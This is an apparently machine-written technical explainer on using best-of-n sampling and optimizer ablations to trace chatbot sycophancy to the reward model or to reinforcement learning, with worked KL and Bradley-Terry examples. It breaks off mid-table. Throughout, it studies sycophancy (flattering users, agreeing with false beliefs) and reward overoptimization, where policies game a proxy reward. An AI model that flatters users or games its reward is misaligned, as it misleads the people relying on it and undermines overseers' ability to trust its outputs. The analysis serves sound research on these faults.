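# Best-of-n sampling and optimizer ablations for tracing failures to reward models or to reinforcement learning

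## The question, and the tools used to answer it

Best-of-n sampling and optimizer ablations are methods for finding out which part of a chatbot's training produced a fault in its behaviour. One common fault is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. For example, a chatbot asked to comment on a poem tends to be more positive if the user adds "I really like the poem". Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They asked for comments on poems, arguments and maths solutions with no hint of the user's opinion, then asked about the same texts with a remark that the user liked or disliked them. They used GPT-4 to judge whether the second set of comments was more positive. The assistants' comments consistently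 shifted toward the user's opinion.

All five assistants had been trained on human feedback, and either of the two parts of that training could be at fault. Developers first fit a reward model, which scores responses, to people's choices between responses. They then use reinforcement learning to adjust the chatbot so that its responses score higher. The reward model may give extra points to praise that matches the user's taste. Alternatively, its scores for poems may be sound, and reinforcement learning may have produced the flattery some other way, for instance by carrying over a habit of agreement from prompts where agreement was right. Both parts may contribute, and some of the flattery may predate them. Developers need to know which part is at fault because a better reward model does little to fix a fault in the learning algorithm. Sharma and colleagues optimized responses against one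 reward model, using both sampling and reinforcement learning, and left the interaction between the two parts to future work.

### From choices to scores

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the basic pipeline as three steps: train a language model that can follow a user's requests, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimize the language model against the reward model. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) first trained GPT-3 to imitate demonstration answers, using about 13,000 prompts. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and the team fitted a reward model to rankings on 33,000 prompts. The reinforcement learning step used 31,000 prompts and no human labels, because the reward model scored every response.

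The policy is the language model that writes the responses, and the base policy is that model before the optimization under study begins. Developers now add further stages, such as reinforcement learning on maths and code that a program can check. Human preferences still dominate the stage that Lambert associates with style and hard-to-quantify tastes, where one would expect flattery and padding to enter.

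Reward models usually rest on a formula for paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If responses A and B to the same prompt have scores r(A) and r(B), then

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose the reward model scores a gushing comment on the poem at 1.5 and a measured comment at 0.5. The difference is 1, so the formula predicts that raters will pick the gushing comment 73% of the time. A difference of 0 would mean 50%, and a difference of 2 would mean 88%. Fitting the model means adjusting its weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each choice adds a loss equal to minus the logarithm of its predicted probability. The loss is 0.31 if the rater picked the gushing comment and 1.31 if the rater picked the measured one. In the second case, fitting moves the two scores closer together.

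Adding ten points to every response's score leaves all these predictions unchanged. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* that pairwise data therefore identify only differences between scores. A score of 1.5 means nothing alone, and a bias toward praise has to appear as a gap between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Liu and colleagues also show that, in the simplest case, fitting the reward model is a logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. A feature that appears more often in winning responses than in losing ones can get a positive weight even if no rater chose a response because of it.

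### Two ways to raise a score

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the base policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, without changing the policy's weights. Suppose the base policy writes only two comments on the poem, a gushing one 30% of the time and a measured one 70% of the time. If the reward model scores the gushing comment higher, best-of-4 returns the measured comment only when all four draws are measured, which happens 24% of the time (0.7⁴), so the gushing share rises to 76%. If the reward model scores the measured comment higher, the gushing share falls below 1%. If the scores are unrelated to gushing, the share stays at 30% however large n is. The method is useful as a probe because a change in the share can only come from the scores.

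However, the probe usually misses rare responses. A response that the base policy writes once in a thousand attempts appears in only about 3% of batches of 32.

Reinforcement learning does change the weights. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced for tasks such as simulated robots and Atari games, each round has three steps when applied to a language model:

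1. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores them.
2. The algorithm computes an advantage for each token (a word or piece of a word), which is an estimate of how much better things went than a second network, the value model, had predicted.
3. The algorithm raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others, within a limit.

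The limit is PPO's main contribution. Write ρ for a token's new probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote it, and A for the advantage. PPO maximizes the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

With ε = 0.2, raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage stops increasing the objective once that probability has grown by 20%. Schulman and colleagues tested this clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. They got 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with no limit.

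*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the value model. The policy generates a group of responses to one prompt, 64 in the original work, and each response's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0 give advantages of about 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Scores of 0.02, 0.01, 0.01 and 0 give the same advantages, because the division removes the scale. A tiny but consistent bias in the reward can therefore affect the policy as strongly as a large one if nothing else separates the responses in the group.

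Reinforcement learning differs from best-of-n in two ways that matter for tracing faults. Each round of training starts from the previous round's policy, so small changes can build up until the policy produces outputs that the base policy almost never produced. The policy also learns on one set of prompts and is used on another, whereas best-of-n applies the reward model directly to the prompt being answered.

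### How far the policy has moved

The usual measure of change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each possible response y, take the optimized policy's probability π(y) and the base policy's probability π₀(y). Then

KL = Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

The result is in nats when the logarithm is natural, and it is zero when the two policies are identical. In the poem example, raising the gushing share from 30% to 76% gives 0.45 nats.

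Developers also use this quantity to limit overoptimization, in which the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure gets worse. A KL penalty subtracts β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) from the reward, so a response that training has made more likely needs a higher score to offset the penalty. Ouyang and colleagues applied the penalty token by token, while Shao and colleagues put a KL term directly into the training loss, with a coefficient of 0.04. The coefficient β and the number of training steps set the optimization pressure in reinforcement learning, and n sets it in best-of-n sampling.

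For best-of-n there is a standard expression that needs no measurement:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This gives 0.64 nats for n = 4, 2.50 for n = 32 and 5.91 for n = 1,000, so n must grow quickly to reach larger distances. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) stopped at n = 12,500, or about 8.4 nats. At that n, generating and scoring the responses to 1,000 prompts took roughly 700 hours of GPU time.

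Researchers long treated the expression as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is an upper bound. The true value is lower when samples can tie in score, as they must when the policy writes the same response twice. The poem example has ties in almost every batch, and its true KL at n = 4 is 0.45 nats, while the expression gives 0.64. Its true KL can't exceed 1.20 nats, the value when every comment gushes, but the expression grows without limit as n increases. The expression is misleading for one-word and multiple-choice answers, but its error is negligible for long free-form responses. If no single response has a probability above one in a million, the bound Beirami and colleagues derive puts the error at n = 32 below 0.002 nats. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*,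 also warn against using KL to compare the amount of optimization between best-of-n and PPO.

### What each comparison can show

To locate a fault, an experimenter changes either the reward or the optimizer and keeps the other fixed. An optimizer ablation changes or removes part of the optimizer. Experiments that change the reward usually swap in a debiased reward model, which has been prompted, penalized, edited or retrained so that it no longer favours the unwanted feature.

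| What changes | What stays fixed | Points to the reward model | Points to reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The optimizer: best-of-n replaces reinforcement learning, or the algorithm loses a component | Reward model, base policy | The fault grows under either optimizer | The fault grows under reinforcement learning only, or stops when the component goes |
| The reward: a debiased model replaces the original | Optimizer, base policy, prompts | The fault shrinks | The fault persists at full strength |
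| The reward: random scores replace the original | Optimizer, base policy, prompts | The fault no longer develops | The fault develops anyway |

Real results seldom point to a single cause. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, tested Starling-LM, an open chatbot. Its comments on poems were more positive than its neutral comments 70% of the time when the user liked the poem and 7% of the time when the user disliked it. Yet when they used the matching reward model for best-of-n sampling on responses from another chatbot, OpenChat-3.5, sycophancy fell as n grew. That result is evidence against the reward model as the cause, but it does not establish that reinforcement learning is the cause. OpenChat-3.5 was already somewhat sycophantic before any selection, so the base policy could also be responsible, and any test of this kind needs a measurement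 at n = 1. A fault that appears only under reinforcement learning can also come from the reward model, if it overrates some unusual response that 32 or even 1,000 samples rarely contain.

Changing the reward avoids that difficulty, because the same algorithm explores under both rewards. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B using GRPO, with rewards from a language model given written grading instructions. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, one run rewarded the value and a paired run rewarded its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the policies agreed with users inappropriately in 39.9% of cases when the instructions rewarded the value and 36.9% when they rewarded the opposite. This gap had grown from 0.3 points at step 10 to 3.0, and all 20 pairs differed in the same direction. The reward clearly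 had an effect, but a small one, since most of the inappropriate agreement occurred under both sets of instructions. The team had picked these 20 values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, and 20 values drawn at random gave gaps in both directions.

To make the reward uninformative in GRPO, the scores must vary at random, independently of what the responses contain. *RePO* (2025), which proposes a variant of the algorithm, notes that the advantage is zero whenever all the responses in a group get the same reward. With a constant score, the policy would therefore get no training signal from the reward, and the experiment would not test the algorithm. Best-of-n on random scores returns an ordinary draw from the base policy, so any change that develops under reinforcement learning with such scores comes from the training procedure.

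### What the raters wanted

None of these comparisons shows why the reward model favours one response over another. Suppose they all show that it scores the gushing comment higher. The raters may have preferred such comments because they knew that people who share a poem they love may want encouragement, or they may have chosen carelessly. Or they may have chosen well on every pair they saw, but because most pairs contained good poems, the reward model learned to favour praise in general. The results in the table would be the same in all three cases.

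There is evidence that raters make mistakes. Sharma and colleagues showed crowd-workers pairs of responses to a user's misconception. One response corrected the misconception with an explanation, and the other agreed with it persuasively. The workers mostly chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They could not look anything up, and they were not the users who held the misconceptions.

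Raters also differ from one another and from users. The contractors hired by Ouyang and colleagues agreed with each other about 73% of the time and had not written most of the prompts they judged. Coste and colleagues treat such disagreement as error and imitate it by flipping a quarter of the labels. Liu and colleagues review models that allow for differences in taste by scoring the same response differently for different raters.

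Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that people's preference for agreeable responses depends on who is asked and how. They measured how much more often people chose the more agreeable of two responses than the less agreeable one. For invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, the more agreeable response led by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on responses to their own prompts. It trailed by 2.3 points in Community Alignment, a dataset built to study differences in values across five countries. A reward model fitted to the Chatbot Arena choices would probably look biased compared with one fitted to the Community Alignment choices. Whether that difference is a defect depends on whose judgment the chatbot is supposed to follow.

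## What sampling and reinforcement learning should each do to a fixed reward

Given the same reward model, best-of-n and reinforcement learning can produce policies that behave differently even when both methods work perfectly. An experimenter comparing them therefore needs to know how much difference to expect before blaming the training process. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) holds the reward fixed and derives how much more or less often a policy agrees with a user's false belief under each method.

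An example makes their formulas easier to follow. Suppose a user asks whether muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising, and adds that they think it does. It does not. The base policy writes three kinds of response:

| Response | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| Plain agreement | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Polished agreement | 0.05 | 2.0 |

The base policy agrees with the user 30% of the time. Its agreeing responses score 0.75 on average and its corrections score 1.0. The reward tilt is the average score for agreement minus the average score for correction, here −0.25. Although corrections score higher on average, the reward model gives its highest score to a rare kind of agreement.

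### The ideal result of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty looks for the policy π that maximizes

average reward − (1/β) × KL(π, π₀)

where π₀ is the base policy. The β of Shapira and colleagues is the inverse of the penalty coefficient that usually carries that letter, so a larger β means a weaker penalty and more optimization pressure. If the policy can take any form at all, the maximum has an exact solution:

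π_β(y) = π₀(y) e^(βr(y)) / Z

Here r(y) is the reward of response y, and Z is the base policy's average of e^(βr), which makes the probabilities sum to 1. π_β is the best policy because the objective equals (log Z − KL(π, π_β)) / β. Only the KL term depends on π, and its minimum is zero, reached when π equals π_β.

The ideal policy is therefore the base policy with each response's probability multiplied by an exponential weight and then rescaled. At β = 2, the weights are 7.4 for correction, 2.7 for plain agreement and 54.6 for polished agreement. The resulting policy corrects the user 60% of the time and agrees 40% of the time, up from 30% under the base policy. At β = 0.5, it agrees only 28% of the time, so whether this reward model raises or lowers sycophancy depends on how strongly the policy is optimized.

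Liu and colleagues describe PPO as a practical algorithm for approximately solving this problem. Shapira and colleagues expect such algorithms to come close to the solution when training runs nearly to convergence and the network is flexible enough to represent it.

### Which way agreement moves

The first theorem of Shapira and colleagues covers any trait g that one can measure in a response, such as its length or whether it agrees with the user:

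change in the average of g = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

The covariance is taken over the base policy's responses and is positive when responses with more of the trait tend to have larger exponential weights. The proof starts from the optimized policy's average of g, which equals the base policy's average of g × e^(βr), divided by Z. Subtracting the base policy's average of g leaves the covariance.

For a trait that is either present or absent, the formula becomes

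change in the share = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the base policy's share of agreeing responses, m₁ is the average exponential weight of those responses, and m₀ is the average weight of the corrections. In the example at β = 2, m₁ is 11.4, m₀ is 7.4 and Z is 8.6, which gives the rise of about 10 points.

The factor p(1 − p) measures how much the base policy varies. It peaks at 0.25 when the policy agrees half the time and is zero when the policy always or never agrees, in which case reweighting its responses cannot change how often it agrees. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a base policy that is confident of the facts, whatever the user believes, has almost no sycophancy to amplify.

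That conclusion holds only if the reward gap is limited, because a large m₁ can make up for a small p. Optimization multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀, so a policy that agrees 1% of the time will agree half the time if m₁/m₀ is 99. At β = 2, a gap of 2.3 points between agreeing and correcting responses is enough to produce that ratio. The same ratio determines the minimal reward correction that Shapira and colleagues derive, which penalizes agreement just enough to bring m₁ down to m₀.

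Under weak pressure the rule is simpler. For small β, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the change in agreement is approximately

β × p(1 − p) × reward tilt

The sign of the tilt then determines whether agreement rises or falls, a prediction that Shapira and colleagues tested on open reward models. In the example, the formula predicts a fall of 0.5 points at β = 0.1, and the exact answer is also 0.5. At β = 2 it predicts a fall of 10.5 points, but agreement rises by 9.7. The approximation fails because the exponential weights concentrate on the highest-scoring responses as β grows. Polished agreement makes up a sixth of the agreeing responses, but at β = 2 it supplies 80% of their weight. Shapira and colleagues construct the opposite case, in which a few very high-scoring corrections turn an initial rise in sycophancy into a fall.

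To predict the effect over many prompts, an experimenter should average p(1 − p) × tilt, since the average tilt can mislead. A prompt with a tilt of 1.0 where the policy agrees 1% of the time contributes about 0.01, but a prompt with a tilt of 0.1 where the policy agrees half the time contributes 0.025.

Shapira and colleagues also trace the tilt back to the raters, using mixed pairs, in which one response agrees with the user and the other corrects them. They take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing response in each mixed pair (0 for an even split, 0.41 for 60%) and average over the pairs. If the Bradley–Terry formula fits the raters' preferences exactly and the data are unlimited, this average equals the reward tilt (Theorem 4). The average can go against the majority preference. If raters prefer agreement 60% of the time on nine-tenths of mixed pairs and 2% of the time on the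 rest, agreement wins 54% of comparisons, yet the tilt is −0.02. Theorem 5 covers an imperfect fit. If all the preference probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the reward model's predictions of them are off by 2 percentage points on average, the tilt can fall short of the average log-odds by at most 0.22. A preference for agreement of about 56% on every mixed pair is then enough to guarantee a positive tilt.

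### Best-of-n reweights by rank

For best-of-n, let U(y) be the share of the base policy's responses that score no higher than y. The best response of all has U = 1, and a median response has U = 0.5. Theorem 3 gives

change in the average of g = n × Cov(g, U^(n−1))

Best-of-n selects a given draw when none of the other n − 1 has a higher reward, which has probability U^(n−1). Since any of the n draws could be the one selected, sampling multiplies a response's probability by nU^(n−1). At n = 16, the multiplier is 16 for the top response, 7.4 for a response at the 95th percentile, and 0.0005 for a median response. This formula is exact for best-of-n, but the formula for reinforcement learning describes an ideal that training may not reach.

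The theorem assumes that no two draws tie for the highest score. To apply it to the example, treat each kind of response as a large family of wordings with very slightly different scores. Plain agreement then occupies the bottom 25% of the ranking, corrections the next 70%, and polished agreement the top 5%. The exact distribution that Beirami and colleagues derived for best-of-n gives the share of agreement as

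0.25ⁿ + (1 − 0.95ⁿ)

The first term is the chance that every draw is plain agreement, and the second is the chance that at least one draw is polished agreement. Best-of-2 agrees 16% of the time, best-of-8 about 34% and best-of-16 about 56%. A few samples are enough to replace most plain agreement with a correction. Polished agreement takes more samples to find, but best-of-n always selects it when it appears. The reward model would therefore appear to reduce sycophancy in an experiment that stopped at n = 4 and to increase it in one that started at n = 16.

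### Ranks against magnitudes

If the reward for polished agreement drops from 2.0 to 1.01, agreement still scores higher than correction, but by 0.01 points instead of 1.

| Method | Agreement when polished agreement scores 2.0 | Agreement when it scores 1.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 30% | 30% |
| Best-of-2 | 16% | 16% |
| Best-of-8 | 34% | 34% |
| Best-of-16 | 56% | 56% |
| Ideal optimum, β = 0.5 | 28% | 26% |
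| Ideal optimum, β = 2 | 40% | 17% |

Best-of-n does not change, because the responses are ranked in the same order. The ideal optimum at β = 2 now lowers agreement instead of raising it. Polished agreement becomes more common than correction once β passes 2.6 with the higher score, but not until β reaches 264 with the lower one. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, but this does not remove the difference. In a large group of responses, the lead of polished agreement over correction still shrinks from 3.1 standard deviations to 0.05.

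Best-of-16 agrees 56% of the time and a well-trained policy at β = 2 agrees 17% of the time, so someone comparing them might credit reinforcement learning with suppressing flattery. With the original scores, best-of-2 moves the policy 0.13 nats from the base policy and cuts agreement to 16%, while the ideal optimum at the same distance agrees 31% of the time. Someone comparing these could just as easily make the opposite mistake and conclude that the reward model is sound and training introduced a fault, even though both calculations are correct.

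*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) shows that, when there are no ties, best-of-n is an ideal form of reinforcement learning on a different reward, one that depends only on how a response ranks among the base policy's responses. The best-of-n weight n × U^(n−1) can be written as n × e^((n−1) log U), which is the exponential weight of the ideal optimum with log U in place of the reward and n − 1 in place of β.

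Best-of-n treats the one-point reward gap and the 0.01 gap alike. Whether this loses information depends on what the size of a gap means. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the one-point gap corresponds to a 73% preference for polished agreement, and the 0.01 gap to 50.25%, almost an even split. On this reading, the size of the gap reflects how strongly raters prefer one answer, and a best-of-n test can make near-indifference look like a strong preference for flattery.

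Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, question whether any true numerical reward exists beyond the ordering of responses when people supply only comparisons. They judge a policy by its win rate, the share of comparisons in which its response beats one from the base policy, and prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is close to the best possible. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, had judged policies by their average true reward and found that best-of-n can fall short even when n is well chosen. The results differ mainly because a win rate, unlike an average reward, depends only on how responses are ordered.

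Even if reward gaps do measure the strength of preference, a developer may not want to optimize the raw rewards. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) proposes passing Bradley–Terry rewards through a log-sigmoid function before training, so that further gains count for less once a response is good. In the example, if the correction's score of 1.0 is the reference point and polished agreement is back at 2.0, the ideal optimum at β = 2 agrees 26% of the time, compared with 40% under the raw scores. The transformation preserves the order of the responses, so best-of-n returns exactly what it did before.

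Experimenters can remove this ambiguity by giving both methods the same information, for example by training on ranks. *InfAlign* (2024) replaces each reward with its quantile among the base policy's responses, which stays the same under any order-preserving change to the reward. Sessa and colleagues estimate the quantile from additional base-policy responses, 16 per prompt in their summarization experiments, and train the policy to imitate best-of-n directly. If a policy trained on ranks still produces more flattery than best-of-n does, the size of the rewards cannot be the reason.

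The other option is to use the reward's magnitudes when sampling. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) studies a method that draws n responses and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to their exponential weights. With enough samples, its output approaches the ideal optimum without any training. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, offer a simpler approximation called Best-of-Poisson, which runs best-of-n with a random n. When rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it comes within 0.007 nats of the ideal optimum. They argue that assuming evenly spread rewards is a minor limitation, because one can transform any reward to fit. The limitation matters more for tracing faults, since that transformation discards the magnitudes. In the example, Best-of-Poisson would give the same result whether polished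 agreement scored 2.0 or 1.01.

### When the two methods nearly coincide

The formula of Sessa and colleagues suggests that best-of-n and the ideal optimum should be identical exactly when the reward increases linearly with log U. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove this when each response is a single symbol and no two rewards are equal. In that case, the methods match if and only if the rewards' distances below their maximum follow an exponential distribution, with many responses close to the top and progressively fewer further down. Fitting a reward model does not force its scores to follow this distribution.

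Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, found that the two methods can be close under broader conditions. They generated base policies and rewards at random and compared best-of-n with the ideal optimum for every n up to 1,000. The KL divergence between the two never exceeded 0.01 nats when there were more than 1,000 possible responses, and it stayed below 0.5 nats when there were fewer than ten. Random rewards are a favourable case, though, because they are unlikely to score one small family of flattering responses far above everything else, as a biased reward model might.

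Yang and colleagues also proved that the methods converge as responses get longer. The proof assumes the policy chooses each token independently of the others and that a response's reward is the sum of its tokens' rewards. Balasundaram and Rameshwar relaxed the first assumption by letting each token depend on a fixed number of earlier ones, and used rewards that add up over neighbouring stretches of text. Neither set of assumptions fits sycophancy well, because whether a response endorses a false belief depends on its overall meaning, which a single "but" can reverse.

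The convergence is also weaker than it may appear, because the quantity that goes to zero is the divergence per token. Two policies can be almost identical by this measure and still differ greatly in how often they flatter the user. For example, a policy that agrees with the user 56% of the time can be as little as 0.39 nats away from one that agrees 17% of the time, which is less than 0.001 nats per token over a 500-token response. The theorem also needs n to grow exponentially with length. Allowing 0.05 nats of change per token over 200 tokens requires about 22,000 samples.

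These results explain why best-of-n often performs about as well as reinforcement learning on average reward, but they do not justify treating it as a substitute for reinforcement learning on a particular trait.

### Responses that sampling cannot reach

Best-of-n can multiply a response's probability by at most n, while the ideal optimum has no such limit. A fourth kind of response in the example could be ornate flattery that the base policy writes once in a million attempts and the reward model scores at 10. Best-of-16 would return it at most 16 times in a million, and best-of-1,000 about once in a thousand. The ideal optimum at β = 2 would return it 98% of the time, and best-of-n would need about four million samples to match that rate.

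Testing the reward model on ordinary responses would probably miss the problem too. Huang and colleagues measure a reward model's error as the average squared difference between its scores and the true rewards on responses from the base policy. If the ornate flattery has a true reward of 0, the 10-point mistake adds only 0.0001 to that average.

Huang and colleagues prove that this limit applies to any method that works from the base policy's samples, its probabilities and the reward model's scores. They compare the method's output with a better policy and define coverage by a number C. To compute C, divide each response's probability under the better policy by its probability under the base policy, then average these ratios over the better policy's responses. If the better policy always gives one response that the base policy writes once in a thousand attempts, C is 1,000. In the worst case,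 the method's true reward falls short of the better policy's by at least

¼ × √(C × average squared error)

Poor coverage thus magnifies small errors in the reward model, and no cleverer way of choosing among the samples can remove the problem.

A real training run might not find the ornate flattery either. PPO and GRPO can reach it only in small steps, and only if slightly ornate responses score a little higher than plain ones. Such steps can add up quickly. The iterated method from Sessa and colleagues trains a policy to imitate best-of-2, then to imitate best-of-2 on its own new responses, and so on. If every round worked perfectly, 22 rounds would equal best-of-n with n above four million.

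If the trained policy is available, an experimenter can easily check for flattery that best-of-n missed by using the reward model to score the policy's flattering responses and corrective responses to the same prompts. If the flattering responses score higher, the reward model is at fault, even though sampling from the base policy didn't reveal the problem.

### Whether optimization can create a bias

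Shapira and colleagues write that optimization pressure "can amplify but does not create these biases", and conclude that the source must lie in the learned reward. This is right for best-of-n and the ideal optimum, because if agreeing and correcting responses have the same distribution of scores on a prompt, the share of agreeing responses stays the same at any pressure.

The raters may still not be the cause. In the original example the tilt is −0.25, so if the reward model fits the raters perfectly, their preferences on mixed pairs lean toward correction on average. Agreement still rises at β = 2 because the few polished responses have the highest rewards. Fitting the reward model can also produce a lean the raters do not have. Shapira and colleagues give a case with four responses whose preferences no Bradley–Terry model can match. The raters lean toward agreement by 0.32 log-odds, but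 the best-fitting reward model has a tilt of −0.07. Swapping the labels "agreement" and "correction" gives a reward model that favours agreement when the raters favour correction.

The claim is weaker for real training runs, because the ideal optimum treats every prompt separately and a neural network does not. Suppose that users are right on 80% of training prompts and wrong on 20%. A faultless reward model gives 1 point for agreeing with a correct user or correcting a mistaken one, and 0 otherwise. The base policy agrees 30% of the time on both kinds of prompt. At β = 2, the ideal optimum would agree with mistaken users only 5% of the time. But if the policy cannot tell the two kinds of prompt apart, it must use a single rate of agreement for both, and the best rate is 59%. Agreement with false beliefs would then be nearly double the base policy's 30%, although the reward model always gives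 it 0 points.

A real chatbot can distinguish true from false claims to some extent, so the effect should usually be smaller than this, though it is largest where the policy knows least. Best-of-n would not show the effect, because it applies the reward model to each prompt separately and would reduce agreement with the mistaken users. Here, a difference between the two methods does point to training.

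Training can also stop well short of the ideal. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that policy-gradient methods, such as PPO and GRPO, learn slowly when the reward model gives similar scores to the responses the policy is likely to write. The minimum time to reach a given improvement grows as the average variance of the rewards shrinks, becoming ten times longer when the variance falls a thousandfold. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps, but experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern. A reward model that ranks every pair correctly can therefore train a policy more slowly than a less accurate one whose scores are more spread out.

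Best-of-n can therefore expose a reward model's preference for flattery that has little effect on the policy during a short training run. If sycophancy grows under sampling but not under reinforcement learning, the algorithm may need more steps rather than be resistant to the bias. Razin and colleagues also show that the same reward model can give widely spread scores to one policy's responses and nearly equal scores to another's, so a result from one base policy may not hold for another.

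Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that limited data, model capacity and computing power could alter the effects they predict. The algorithm's update rules and random variation in the sampled responses can also change a policy, regardless of which responses the reward model scores highly, which is why experimenters also train on random rewards.

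## Comparing amounts of optimization between best-of-n and PPO

An experimenter who runs best-of-n and PPO on the same reward model has to decide which n to compare with which stage of PPO training. If the PPO policy turns out more sycophantic, the reason may simply be that training optimized it more strongly for the reward. Gao and colleagues ran the founding experiment on this problem, optimizing an imperfect reward with each method and tracking how the true reward changed.

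### A gold reward model in place of raters

Measuring true quality across many runs would take too many human judgments, so Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter reward model of Ouyang and colleagues as the ground truth, or "gold" model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred, and set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 policy against each proxy, using best-of-n and PPO without a KL penalty, and recorded the proxy and gold scores. They shifted both scores so that the base policy averaged 0, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1.

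The gold model's scores are correct by definition, so this measures exactly how far each proxy misdirects optimization. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment leaves out human raters' mistakes. For example, a response that wins a rater's approval through flattery would count as good here.

### The two curves

Under both methods the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the base policy. Gao and colleagues use the square root because KL behaves like a squared distance. They found that these formulas fit the gold score well:

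best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

PPO: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β take different values for each method. For best-of-n, the gold score initially rises by α per unit of distance d, and the average gain per unit falls by β with each further unit. For PPO, α is the gold score at d = 1, where the logarithm is zero. The average gain per unit then falls by β each time d grows by a factor of 2.72, so the decline comes later and is more gradual.

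Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trying several. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted their results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The PPO formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails close to the base policy.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/2β and its height is α²/4β. (The caption to Gao and colleagues' chart of peak scores mistakenly gives the location, α/2β, as the height.) With illustrative values of α = 1.2 and β = 0.3, the gold score peaks at 1.2 when d = 2, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 4 nats, or about 150 samples.

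For PPO, the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals βd. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, the peak is 1.48 at d = 7.4, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 55 nats.

### Why the gold score falls

Larger proxies had smaller values of β under both methods, so the gold score held up under more optimization. Under PPO, a single value of α fitted proxies of every size. Policy size mattered much less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than the smaller one because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Gao and colleagues tried only two policy sizes, but in their setup the damage from optimization depended mainly on the reward model.

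Random error in the proxy cannot explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. A response that scores two points above average on the proxy then has an expected gold score one point above average, because noise accounts for half of its expected lead. The gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score, but it never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

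The average curve can also hide an abrupt change in what the policy writes. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports the same rise and fall in legal reasoning models, and describes the failure as both a loss of ability and a switch in the policy's output mode.

### Matching by KL and matching by proxy score

PPO took far more KL than best-of-n to raise the gold score, and also far more to lower it. The KL of best-of-n grows only roughly with log n, but PPO's steps build on one another, so without a penalty its KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of PPO's KL comes from changes unrelated to the reward, such as a drift from writing "do not" to writing "don't", which moves the policy away from the base policy without changing the proxy or gold score.

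When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike. However, PPO started with a larger gap between the proxy and gold scores, so it needed a higher proxy score to match best-of-n's gold score. Its gold score later reached a higher peak than best-of-n's.

The choice of measure can therefore decide which optimizer looks more harmful. Take the illustrative coefficients above, and suppose the proxy score rises by 1.4 per unit of d under best-of-n and by 0.9 under PPO. (Gao and colleagues found that proxy scores rose roughly in a straight line.) An experimenter has a PPO policy at 9 nats and looks for a best-of-n policy to compare it with:

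| Policy | KL (nats) | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 9.0 | 2.7 | 1.14 |
| Best-of-n with the same KL (n ≈ 22,000) | 9.0 | 4.2 | 0.90 |
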